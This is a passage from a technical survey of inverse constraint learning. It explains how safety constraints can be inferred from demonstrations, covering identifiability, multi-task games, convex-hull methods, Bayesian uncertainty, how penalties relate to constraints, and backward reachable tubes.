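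In one example, Chou and colleagues hid a U-shaped obstacle in a five-by-five grid and supplied four demonstrations. The demonstrated cells alone left 256 possible maps. Adding the shorter paths that the demonstrator did not take reduced this to three. The learner could then tell that at least one of two remaining cells was forbidden, but not whether it was the first, the second, or both. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because no task in the grid has a shorter path that passes through one of these cells without the other.

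For continuous motion, the program guarantees that every cell it marks unsafe is unsafe only if each cell is wholly safe or wholly unsafe and each sampled path has at least one recorded point in every cell it crosses. Without the second condition, a path might clip the obstacle between two recorded points, and the program would then mark a safe cell elsewhere on the path as unsafe. In that case, the program guarantees only that the marked cells lie within the obstacle plus a margin as wide as the distance the system could travel during the sampled path. The experiments did not enforce the second condition. In one test with a simulated car, the longest sampled path lasted 14.1 seconds, so the formal margin was at least the distance the car could drive in that time. Chou and colleagues call this bound quite conservative, but the program did mark some safe cells near one corner of the obstacle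 as unsafe.

Even when the guarantee holds in full, it rules out spurious constraints but not missing ones. A robot that avoided only the cells guaranteed to be unsafe could still drive into any unknown cell. To be safe, it would have to avoid the unknown cells too, which would limit it to places the demonstrator had been.

Extra assumptions can help identify constraints that the demonstrations leave ambiguous. When Chou and colleagues added a preference for maps in which neighbouring cells have the same label, the program recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error, though this version has no guarantee. In another test, the hidden rule was a limit on the steepness of the ground. The program was told that the rule depended on steepness, and it recovered the exact limit from a single demonstration. All ground with the same slope has the same label, so a short path can show whether distant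 places are safe.

### Inference as a game

Kim and colleagues call recovering the whole constraint "a red herring on realistic problems". They look instead for a constraint good enough to produce safe behaviour, which they find by setting up a game between two parts of the learning program.

Let $J(\pi,r)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi,c)$ be its expected total cost, and let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrator's policy. In round $i$, the policy player takes the current constraint $c_i$ and finds the policy $\pi_i$ that earns the most reward while costing no more than the demonstrator's policy does. The constraint player then looks back over all the policies so far and chooses

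$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\ \frac1T\sum_{j\le i}\big[J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big]-R(c).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_c$ is the set of candidate constraints, $T$ is the number of steps in a run, and $R$ is a term that keeps the chosen constraint from changing too much between rounds. The constraint player heavily penalizes whatever the learner does that the demonstrator does not. The next policy has to avoid that behavior, so it loses any excess reward that depended on it.

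The constraint player's regret measures how much better it would have done by choosing the single best constraint in hindsight and keeping it throughout. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average regret per round. Kim and colleagues prove that in at least one round the resulting policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,c^*)\le J(\pi_E,c^*)+\bar\epsilon\,T,$$

where $c^*$ is the true constraint. The learner earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and breaks the true rule no more, apart from a regret term that shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

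The proof works even if $c_i$ never equals $c^*$. The first half holds because the cost limit in each round is the demonstrator's own cost, so the demonstrator's policy is always permitted and the best permitted policy earns at least as much. The second half holds because $c^*$ is one of the candidates. If the learner's policies kept violating the true constraint more than the demonstrator did, the constraint player would have high regret for not choosing $c^*$. Low regret therefore means few violations beyond the demonstrator's, whichever constraints the player chose.

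In the lion example, a ban on the first plank of the lower bridge would satisfy the theorem just as well as a ban on the whole bridge, because both keep the agent off it. The difference would matter only in a new task that began halfway across. The theorem covers only the task that produced the demonstrations. It also assumes that the candidate set contains the true constraint and that the policy player solves its problem exactly in every round.

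A constraint can be fully recovered when the set of candidates is small. In two tests with the simulated robot Ant, Kim and colleagues allowed only linear functions of the robot's velocity or position, and one task was enough to recover the constraint. After ten rounds, the error in the constraint was 0.006 for the speed limit and 0.000 for the boundary line. Both policies earned more reward than the demonstrator, but the boundary policy had fewer violations than the demonstrator and the speed-limit policy had slightly more.

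Kim and colleagues also tried a loose adaptation of the 2018 method on these tasks and got errors of 0.246 and 0.311. Randomly sampling whole trajectories would not work when a run has over a thousand steps in about 30 dimensions, so they used reinforcement learning to search for higher-reward behaviour instead. They searched only once, without updating the constraint and searching again.

### Ten tasks in a maze

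When the candidate set is a neural network, a single task leaves the constraint player too much freedom, and it drifts towards the familiar solution of banning everything unseen. Kim and colleagues address this by using several tasks that share one rule, such as the kitchen robot's rule against breaking plates. Each task has its own reward and policy player, but a single constraint player must choose one constraint for all of them. If the demonstrator crosses the kitchen floor to reach the sink, that recording counts against any constraint that bans the floor, even one that fits the recordings of toast-making. Different rewards also lead the policies to different places, so together they encounter more of the real hazards.

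The main test used the Ant robot in a maze with walls it could walk through, at a cost of one unit per step. Each of ten tasks had a different goal in the right-hand column and two possible starting points on the left. The learner received recordings of all ten tasks but trained only in a version of the maze without the wall costs, so it had to infer from the recordings where the walls were.

A network trained on one task inferred so many nonexistent walls that they would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Kim and colleagues then trained ten networks, one per task, and combined their outputs, either by averaging them or by taking the highest cost for each cell. Neither method worked, probably because many of the other nine networks assign a high cost to a corridor used in only one task. Those costs raise the corridor's average, and a single one is enough to mark it as forbidden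 when the maximum is used. Only a network trained on all ten tasks together recovered the walls, and only approximately. Its policies matched the demonstrator's reward and violations on the known tasks after a single round, well before the map was accurate, as the theorem would suggest.

### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues use geometry to describe when demonstrations fully determine the constraint. A policy's occupancy measure is a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair, and the policy's total cost is a weighted sum of its visits to those pairs. A budget therefore divides the space with a flat boundary between safe and unsafe policies, and the true cost function is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

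Two points determine a line, three determine a plane, and in general a flat boundary takes as many points as its space has dimensions. The learner therefore needs as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs. Each must be optimal for its task and lie exactly on the boundary, so that the demonstrator would have earned more reward under a looser rule. None may be a mixture of the others. Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine grid with eight moves has 648 state-action pairs, so it would require 648 suitable tasks. For a robot with continuous states, the learner would need infinitely many.

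The result also requires each policy to lie in the interior of the space of possible policies, which means that it visits every reachable pair at least occasionally. A demonstrator who obeys a hard constraint fails this condition because they never visit the forbidden pairs. The result can therefore apply to a budget such as an energy allowance, but not to a ban on touching the lion. Even a unique answer might not be the set of harmful states, since *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint learning recovers a larger set.

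The more useful result is statistical. A learner doesn't need to know the cost of states that no task will ever tempt it to enter. Suppose that the training tasks and all future tasks are independent draws from the same distribution. The number of training tasks $K$ then needs to be of the order of

$$\frac{T^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}_c|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}_c|$ is the number of candidate constraints. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned constraint then leads to policies that on average earn at most $2\epsilon T$ less than the demonstrator and exceed the demonstrator's violations by at most $\bar\epsilon T+3\epsilon T$. The logarithm means that the learner can afford a very large set of candidates. Precision costs much more, since halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many tasks.

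The bound applies to the average over tasks, so a robot could do well on 99 tasks and cause serious damage on the hundredth without breaking it. It also stops applying once the tasks change. If the training goals were all in the right-hand column of a maze, the bound doesn't cover a goal in the middle. The proof assumes a finite list of candidates, though Kim and colleagues expect it to extend to infinite sets such as neural networks.

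Later work has adopted the multi-task method without closing these gaps. Yang and Sibai used it in 2025 as the first stage of their safety filter. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still wrote that few ICRL methods guarantee accurate recovery.

### Staying between the demonstrations

All of these results require knowing the reward for every task. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement. Its method, CoCoRL, uses only the fact that the demonstrators were safe and doesn't try to infer what they declined to do.

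Suppose one driver averages three hard brakes and one close pass per trip, and another averages one hard brake and three close passes. Both obey an unknown rule that limits a weighted sum of these two averages. A third driver who drove like the first on half of their trips and like the second on the rest would average two of each. Their weighted sum would be halfway between those of the first two drivers, so it must also be within the limit. The same holds for any mixture of any number of safe policies, and for any number of such rules at once.

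CoCoRL describes each demonstrated policy by its average totals for a list of features, such as speed or distance from the road edge. It treats a policy as safe if its totals fall in the convex hull of these points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Each flat side of the hull is equivalent to a cost function with a budget, so an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the best policy inside the hull for any new reward. This is safe even if the demonstrators aren't optimal, because their skill affects only how quickly the hull grows to include the best safe policies.

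Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and constraints under which every demonstration was optimal and that policy is unsafe. One therefore has to be very cautious when the rewards are unknown. For example, a third driver who averaged one hard brake and one close pass would fall outside the hull of the first two. Most people would call that driver the safest of the three, but the method has no information that fewer hard brakes or close passes are better.

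Kim and colleagues object that this approach forces the learner "to simply replay previous expert behavior", so it may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues' own experiments, in ten-by-ten grid worlds, compared CoCoRL with a simple baseline that stored all the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each new reward. The two performed identically when the dynamics stayed the same, even with new goals, which supports the objection. CoCoRL did better only when the dynamics changed and made the stored policies unsafe, which weakens the objection in that setting.

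The other setting was a simulated road junction. The demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the new task was to go straight on. CoCoRL did this safely and earned a good reward once it had about 200 demonstrations, while the remembered policies did much worse. This was possible because the features summarised each drive by a handful of quantities, such as position, speed and heading, and driving straight on can have totals that lie between those of a left turn and a right turn. When the features list every state-action pair separately, far fewer new behaviours fall between the demonstrated ones.

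Coarse features are risky because the safety proof assumes that the true costs are weighted sums of the listed features, so it doesn't cover a hazard that the list leaves out. The junction results also include cases where the optimiser found no policy inside the hull and the car fell back on stopping before the junction and staying there, which is safe but earns no reward. Lindner and colleagues checked that every policy the optimiser did find inside the hull was safe.

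### Reporting what remains uncertain

Most methods return a single constraint even when several fit the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues give an example of one detour that any of three forbidden regions could explain. The usual solution is to choose the smallest region. This is a sensible default, but users can't tell which parts of the resulting constraint came from the demonstrations and which came from the preference for small regions.

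Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over constraints instead. In the five-by-five grid, three maps remain possible. If they are equally likely, each of the two doubtful cells is forbidden in two of them and so has a two-thirds chance of being unsafe, while the status of every other cell is certain. A planner can use these probabilities to avoid both cells or to decide to ask someone. The method, BICRL, can learn from fragments of trajectories or isolated state-action pairs, and it can handle imperfect demonstrators and random outcomes.

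A distribution also shows where another demonstration might help, as in Qiu and colleagues' method for choosing new tasks. But it can't create evidence that the tasks don't provide. In the grid, the two-thirds would stay the same no matter how many more shortest paths the demonstrator walked. A different kind of evidence may help here. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask the user to rank groups of demonstrations, so the learner can distinguish minor violations from serious ones. Their method also avoids training a new policy at every step.

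Someone must still choose which constraint from the distribution the robot should obey. Earlier neural methods, including VICRL, use the average constraint. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the average is not guaranteed to be strict enough. Their method, CA-ICRL, lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

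The network outputs a beta distribution for each trajectory, which is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a fraction. The fraction here is the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe. The method then uses a pessimistic value from this distribution, one that the true fraction exceeds with the chosen probability. Suppose a trajectory closely resembles $n$ demonstrations and nothing counts against it. At 90% confidence, its score is $0.1^{1/(n+1)}$:

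| Similar demonstrations | Average of the distribution | Score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With few demonstrations, the pessimistic score is far below the average, and the constraint is strict. As demonstrations accumulate, the two converge and the constraint loosens. The user can therefore tell whether there are enough demonstrations. If the best policy under a constraint at 90% confidence earns too little reward to be useful, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level.

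Subramanian and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots and two motorway tasks. In one task, a walking robot was forbidden to go too far backwards. Raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With confidence fixed at 80%, fewer than 20% of runs had a violation whether the method had 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below the 30% target on four of the five robots. The exception was Biased Pendulum, a pole-balancing task on which every method they tested did badly.

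That failure matters because the method doesn't guarantee that its stated confidence is correct. Training adjusts the beta distributions to make the demonstrations likely, so whether a stated confidence of 70% is accurate has to be tested by experiment. In a separate test of how well the predicted probabilities matched the true labels, CA-ICRL did better than VICRL on four robots and about the same on the pendulum.

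The experiments also compare the confidence level, which is the chance that the constraint is strict enough, with the violation rate, which is the share of runs that break the true rule. A constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to a violation in every run or in none, depending on whether the reward favours moving towards the gap. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that a high confidence level does not guarantee a policy free of violations. The confidence level covers only the uncertainty from having too few demonstrations. The method still assumes a known reward and demonstrators who never make mistakes, and if either assumption is false, collecting more demonstrations could make the learner more confident in the wrong constraint.

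## Is an inferred constraint different from a penalty in the reward?

When a demonstrator avoids a route, inverse constraint learning attributes this to a rule, while inverse reinforcement learning would attribute it to a penalty in the reward. Both explanations may predict the same behaviour on the demonstrated task, but their predictions can differ when the rewards or the dynamics change.

### A penalty that looks like a ban

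In the three-route example, routes A, B and C have rewards of −2, −3 and −4, $\beta$ is 1, and all ten demonstrations use B. The maximum-likelihood method inferred a ban on A. Suppose instead that A is open but carries a penalty of 3, which lowers its reward to −5. The demonstrator then takes A with probability 0.090, so there is a 39% chance that none of the ten runs use it. The demonstrations are only about 2.6 times as probable under the ban as under the penalty, which is weak evidence for the ban.

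Now imagine a new task in which A is worth 5 more than before.

| | Probability of A at first | Chance that ten runs all avoid A | Probability of A once it is worth 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.665 | 0.00002 | 0.997 |
| Penalty of 3 | 0.090 | 0.39 | 0.936 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.00009 | 0.999 | 0.013 |
| Ban | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the penalty of 3 now takes A about 94% of the time, while the agent with the ban still never takes it. That difference matters a great deal if A is a road through a minefield. With a penalty of 10, the agent takes A less often, but a large enough reward would outweigh that penalty too.

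### When a penalty and a constraint are equivalent

For soft constraints, some penalty in the reward usually produces exactly the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove this under two conditions in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner is given the constraints and infers the reward, which is the reverse of inverse constraint learning, but the equivalence doesn't depend on which of the two is unknown.

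They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\mu$, so its expected total reward is the weighted sum $\langle r,\mu\rangle$ and its expected total cost is $\langle c,\mu\rangle$. With a single constraint, the agent solves

$$\max_{\mu}\ \langle r,\mu\rangle-f(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle c,\mu\rangle\le\alpha .$$

The function $f$ is a regulariser, a term that discourages some kinds of policy. In the maximum-entropy model it is minus the policy's entropy, so it discourages predictable behaviour. The first condition is that $f$ is strictly convex, which ensures that only one policy is best. The second is Slater's condition, which means roughly that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. There is then a multiplier $\lambda^*\ge 0$ for which the same policy is also the only solution of the unconstrained problem

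$$\max_{\mu}\ \langle r-\lambda^* c,\mu\rangle-f(\mu).$$

The proof uses the Lagrangian. With the right multiplier, the best constrained policy also maximises the penalised objective. Strict convexity means this objective has only one maximiser, so the two problems have the same solution.

Suppose a rule allows route A on at most 9% of runs. Then $\lambda^*$ is 3, and the best policy under the rule takes A on exactly 9% of runs and divides the rest between B and C, just like the agent with the penalty of 3.

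A stricter budget needs a larger multiplier, about 5.3 for a limit of 1% and 7.6 for a limit of 0.1%. For a limit of zero, no finite multiplier is enough, because a maximum-entropy agent takes every open route with positive probability. A hard ban also fails Slater's condition, since no policy can have a total cost below zero. The equivalence therefore holds for energy budgets and tolerances, but ever larger penalties can only approach a ban on the minefield.

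### Why the equivalence needs regularisation

Without the regulariser, several policies may be equally good under the penalised reward, and some of them may break the constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1. The constraint allows the better action at most three-quarters of the time, so the best policy takes it exactly that often.

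No penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. The agent always takes the better action if the penalty on it is below 1, and never takes it if the penalty is above 1. At exactly 1, both actions are worth 0, so every policy is optimal, including the one that always breaks the rule. An algorithm that maximizes this reward could therefore return any policy, not just the constrained one.

### Why the penalty may not carry over

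Even when the equivalence holds, the right penalty depends on the task's reward and dynamics. In the 9% example, making A worth 5 more raises the necessary multiplier from 3 to 8. If a landslide instead closes route B, the agent with the penalty of 3 takes A about 27% of the time, three times as often as the rule allows, and the multiplier would have to rise to about 4.3. An agent needs the rule itself to recalculate the multiplier after such changes, because the penalised reward alone doesn't contain enough information.

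A learner can also make the opposite error and mistake the effect of a constraint for part of the reward. In another two-action example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the actions are worth 0 and 2, and the agent maximises entropy as well as reward. Without a constraint it would take the better action 88% of the time, but a rule again limits that action to 75%. A learner that doesn't know about the rule will infer that the better action is worth only about 1.1 more than the other. If someone then lifts the rule, the learner will predict that the agent takes the better action 75% of the time, when it will actually do so 88% of the time.

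Knowing about the rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Any reward difference of 1.1 or more between the two actions would lead to the same behaviour, because the rule stops the agent from choosing the better action more than 75% of the time. In an unconstrained problem with entropy regularisation, demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping, which adds a value for being in each state and subtracts the discounted value expected at the next state. Potential shaping never changes the best policy. When a constraint limits the demonstrator, the demonstrations may not determine the reward even up to potential shaping.

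Potential shaping is harmless only as long as the dynamics stay the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to work under slightly different dynamics and every possible budget only if it differs from the true reward by at most a constant. A single demonstrator's behaviour can never establish this if there is more than one state and the learner considers every possible reward function. Restricting the candidate rewards can make this possible, provided that no two candidates differ only by potential shaping, the cost, or a combination of the two.

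They tested this in a grid world of 36 cells with two constrained areas. The learner received the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure, so a lack of data couldn't cause errors. Some learners considered only rewards on the border cells, which satisfies the restriction, and others considered rewards on any cell. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of the best possible objective value, first with the constraints in place and then after they were removed.

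| What the learner assumed | With the constraints | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints known, rewards on the border | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Constraints known, rewards anywhere | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| No constraints, rewards on the border | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No constraints, rewards anywhere | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The learner in the last row did fairly well on the original task because its flexible reward could represent the constraints as penalties. It did worst once the constraints were gone, because the penalties remained in its reward. A good match on the original task is therefore poor evidence that the learner has separated the goal from the constraints.

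### The case for learning a penalty anyway

Hugessen argues that, for a single task, separating the multiplier from the cost makes training harder for no benefit. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning solves a problem with three layers,

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c)\big],$$

where $J(\pi,r)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The cost $c$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the set of candidate costs contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members, $\lambda c$ is itself a candidate, so the learner can search for it directly and drop the middle layer.

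The remaining problem is inverse reinforcement learning in which the learner keeps the known nominal reward $r$ and infers only a correction, $-c$. Hugessen also proves that when rewards and costs are both linear functions of the same features, any solution to a suitably shifted inverse reinforcement learning problem solves the constraint problem too.

The condition on the candidate costs excludes Anwar and colleagues' classifier, whose scores lie between 0 and 1 and so can't be scaled up freely. It also conflicts with Kim and colleagues' regret bounds, which need a bounded set of candidates. Hugessen considers this a small loss in practice, because those regret bounds often don't apply to large neural networks.

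The reduction works less well when several tasks share a soft constraint. In the 9% example, the original task needs a multiplier of 3, and the task with the more valuable route A needs 8. A single fixed penalty can't suit both tasks, so they need a shared cost with a separate multiplier for each task.

Hugessen tested the simpler method on five simulated robots, mostly with hidden limits on their position. The tests measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of runs with any violation. The baseline was a published implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method. The results combined five training runs per robot, using four summary statistics, including the mean and median.

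A basic version of the simpler method had fewer violations than the baseline, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four statistics. Its rewards were generally higher, though not always significantly. An improved version earned significantly more reward on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from replacing a hard limit on the learned cost with a softer penalty that pushes the cost of the demonstrated states towards zero.

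These results show that the middle layer isn't necessary for good performance on the original task, but not that removing it caused the improvement, because the two methods also trained their policies differently. Hugessen used soft actor-critic (SAC), while the baseline used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The nested method performed poorly when run with SAC, so no comparison isolated the effect of removing the layer. On two of the five robots, the uncertainty ranges for the simpler method and the baseline overlapped on both measures.

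Hugessen's team then tried the method on small robot cars and described the work in a blog post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*. The known reward was for speed, and the hidden rule was to stay in the right-hand lane. The demonstrator was an automatic controller with access to the exact position of the car and the lanes. In simulation, the learner drove well, and on a large circuit it stayed in its lane almost twice as much of the time as a car trained on speed alone. It also made a few successful turns around a real track.

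The comparison shows how hard it is to balance a goal against a penalty. A car trained on a hand-designed reward and another trained by inverse reinforcement learning from scratch mostly kept to their lane but hardly moved. The cars that received the speed reward moved well but spent more time outside the lane. A learned penalty gave a better compromise than the alternatives, but the car still broke the rule.

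### What happens when the task changes

Yue and colleagues compare the two approaches. They call the penalty approach inverse reward correction and agree that it is easier to train. They assume a learner that can sample every state-action pair equally often, and they bound the number of samples it needs to estimate the full set of corrections, or of costs, that could explain the demonstrator. The bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for reward correction and $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ for explicit constraints, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99.

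Both figures are upper bounds, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, a plausible reason for a gap is that to infer an explicit constraint, the learner has to estimate whether each action the demonstrator didn't use would have earned more than what the demonstrator did. This is harder when the difference is small, so the bound grows as the difference shrinks.

The extra work helps when the task changes. In Yue and colleagues' example, one path earns 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and a safe path earns 1. The demonstrator takes the safe path. A reward correction of −1.5 at the unsafe state explains this choice, because it reduces the unsafe path's value to 0.5. If the wind then changes so that the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe path earns 0.5, the same correction leaves the unsafe path worth 1, and the agent takes it. A rule that forbids the unsafe state would still keep the agent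 on the safe path.

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that every cost function their explicit method could infer keeps the agent out of certain state-action pairs in the new environment. These are the pairs that would earn more than the demonstrator's own choice in both the old environment and the new one. The guarantee is useful but narrow, because it doesn't cover hazards that offered no advantage in the old task.

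Soft constraints have no such guarantee, because a policy within the budget may occasionally visit any state-action pair. Yue and colleagues argue that an explicit cost is still more robust than a correction when rewards change. The 9% example supports their argument, since the rule and the cost stay the same while the multiplier changes.

They also tested both approaches in four grid worlds. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in the original environments and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. Reward correction learned faster in the original environments. In the new ones it led to policies that entered forbidden cells, while the explicit costs led to safe policies that earned about as much as the demonstrator.

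A policy that is safe in a new environment may still perform poorly, so Yue and colleagues also bound the loss in performance. The bound loosens as the inferred cost becomes less accurate and as the new dynamics differ more from the old. They assume that the true constraint stays the same and that the agent visits every permitted state at least occasionally.

### Can a learned penalty become a constraint?

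Hugessen's claim that nothing is lost in transfer seems to contradict Yue and colleagues because the two consider different procedures. Yue and colleagues' grid-world results come from adding the old correction to the new reward unchanged. Hugessen proposes to take the learned cost out of the reward, impose it as a constraint on the new task, and find a new multiplier.

In the two-path example, Hugessen's procedure works. The correction gives the unsafe state a cost of 1.5 and everything else a cost of 0. With a budget of zero, no policy may enter the unsafe state, whatever reward each path gives, so the exact size of the cost no longer matters. Gaurav and colleagues point out that multiplying a cost and its budget by the same number gives an equivalent constraint, whereas multiplying a penalty changes the agent's behaviour.

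The conversion works only if the correction penalizes the unsafe state. A bonus of 1.5 for the safe path would explain the demonstrator's behavior just as well, but it would leave the unsafe state with no cost to transfer. Hugessen largely avoids this problem by pushing the learned costs to be positive.

Small penalties on harmless options are harder to deal with. In the three-route example, a learner may also penalise route C, the worst route, since nobody uses it and the penalty doesn't conflict with the data. This makes little difference as a penalty in the reward, but as a constraint with a budget of zero it bans the route. Someone therefore has to decide how large a cost must be before it counts as a prohibition. Yue and colleagues' conditions for explicit costs avoid this in theory, because they allow an unused action to have a higher cost than the demonstrator's own only if it would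 have earned more reward. Practical methods don't check this condition exactly.

### When the reward is unknown too

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows the nominal reward, or at least most of it. A learner that has to infer both the reward and the constraint needs another source of information.

One option is to limit the possible rewards to a known family, as Chou and colleagues did in their 2020 work on the KKT conditions. They describe the demonstrator's objective as a cost $J(\xi,w)$ with unknown weights $w$, such as how much the demonstrator cares about distance in each direction. The learner solves the KKT conditions for $w$, the constraint parameters and the multipliers together. If $J$ is linear in the weights and the forbidden areas are boxes, the same kind of mixed-integer program as before can find them all. The learner treats a point as certainly unsafe only if it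 is unsafe under every combination of weights and constraint that fits the demonstrations, so uncertainty about the objective can only reduce what the learner can prove.

How much the learner can infer about the constraint depends on which objectives it considers possible for the demonstrator. Chou and colleagues compared two families of objectives, using demonstrations of a path around a box. The first had only two weights, for horizontal and vertical movement, each between −5 and 5. The second had 20 weights, each between 0.001 and 5. The learner recovered the safe and unsafe areas completely with the second family but learned nothing about them with the first. Negative weights reward movement, so under the first family the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path as long as possible, with no box in the way.

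A family with many parameters can therefore be safer than one with few, as long as it excludes objectives that could explain the detour without an obstacle. Excluding them requires some knowledge of the demonstrator. In this example, it was enough to know that the demonstrator disliked moving further than necessary.

Another option is a baseline task, in which the learner observes the demonstrator where the suspected rule doesn't apply. If people take route A two-thirds of the time when they know it is open, and never take it after a sign goes up, dislike of the route is a poor explanation for the change. The learner can use the baseline to estimate the nominal reward, then use that reward to infer the rule. But the reward has to carry over from the baseline to the real task, which is a demanding requirement when the dynamics differ, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem shows. The baseline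 must also be free of the rule, or the learner will include part of the rule in the reward.

Several tasks with different rewards can help distinguish a penalty from a ban. If the demonstrator still avoids route A when it is worth 5 more, a penalty of 3 is unlikely. A demonstrator with that penalty would avoid A only about 6% of the time, so one run without A favours the ban by about 16 to 1. Ten such runs would have a probability of about one in a trillion under the penalty.

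A penalty of 10 would easily pass the same test, since ten runs without A would then have a probability of 0.88. Demonstrations can show that a penalty is larger than the rewards the demonstrator has turned down, but not that it is infinite. Treating the result as a hard constraint assumes that the demonstrator would also turn down rewards larger than any in the data. That assumption is reasonable for a lion or a minefield, but it comes from prior knowledge of those dangers, not from the demonstrations.

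### How a preference becomes a ban

When the nominal reward is wrong, the learner may mistake an ordinary preference for a ban. Suppose nothing is forbidden, but the demonstrator finds route A noisy and would give up 3 units of reward to avoid it. The learner's nominal reward covers only travel time, so it assigns A a value of −2. The learner therefore predicts that the demonstrator will use A on two-thirds of runs.

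There is a 39% chance that A never appears in ten runs, in which case Scobee and Sastry's algorithm will ban A, as it did in the original example. More demonstrations help with a mild preference like this one. In 50 runs, the chance that A never appears falls below 1%, and a single appearance is enough to prevent the ban. They help much less with a strong preference. If the demonstrator would give up 10 units to avoid the noise, A would appear about once in 11,000 runs, and each further run without it would seem to confirm a constraint that doesn't exist.

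Such a spurious ban may do little harm in everyday use, since the robot takes the quieter road. It does more harm when the banned route becomes much more valuable, for example if the robot is an ambulance. The learner could guard against this by including a possible dislike of A in the reward, but then it may treat a real prohibition as a dislike, and a large enough reward would send the robot down a dangerous route.

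## Does the inferred boundary mark the harm or the point of no return?

Even when the learner has the right reward and the danger is real, the inferred boundary may lie short of the danger itself. A driver who must never hit a wall will also never approach it too fast to stop, so the recordings contain neither crashes nor the last moments before a crash. Control engineers call the states in which the harm has already happened the failure set. The backward reachable tube (BRT) contains the failure set and every state from which the system can no longer be sure of avoiding it. Qadri and colleagues argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the BRT.

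### Two cars and a wall

A car travelling at speed $v$ that can brake at rate $b$ needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m, and a car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m. Both cars have the same failure set, which is touching the wall while moving. Their tubes differ because each car can no longer avoid hitting the wall once its distance from the wall is less than its own stopping distance.

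Applying a boundary inferred from the first car to the second would allow the second car to travel at 10 m/s only 15 m from the wall. From there, it would hit the wall at 5 m/s even with full braking. A boundary learned from the second car would be too cautious for the first, which would have to start braking at 20 m when 10 m would be enough. The two cars could also be the same car on a dry road and a wet one.

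### Why safe behaviour fits both sets

Qadri and colleagues begin with a lemma about two demonstrators. Both want to maximise some measure of performance $P(\pi)$. The first must never enter the failure set $\mathcal F$, and the second must never enter the tube:

$$\max_\pi P(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\pi,\mathbb 1_{\mathcal F})=0,\qquad\quad \max_\pi P(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\pi,\mathbb 1_{\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)})=0 .$$

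Here $\mathbb 1_{\mathcal F}$ is a cost of 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and $J$ is the expected total cost, as before. By the lemma, the two problems have the same solutions. A policy that enters the tube will end up in the failure set whatever it does next, so a policy that never fails never enters the tube. The failure set is part of the tube, so a policy that stays out of the tube never fails. The two rules therefore permit the same policies, so we can't distinguish them using further recordings of the same car.

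Scobee and Sastry's likelihood also can't distinguish the tube from the failure set if every run lasts long enough for any car that enters the tube to crash. Banning either one then eliminates the same trajectories, so both constraints get the same score. A preference for small constraints would favour the failure set, but that preference comes from the learner's designer.

The lemma depends on two conditions that real recordings may not meet. The first is that runs don't end too early. A racing driver can cross the finish line at full speed just in front of a wall, and if the recording stops at the line, it includes a state from which a crash is unavoidable but not the crash itself. The second is that demonstrators guard against the worst possible disturbance, such as a strong gust of wind. The tube includes every state from which that disturbance would cause a failure, so a demonstrator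 who ignores unlikely gusts may pass through it without failing.

### What the learning game returns

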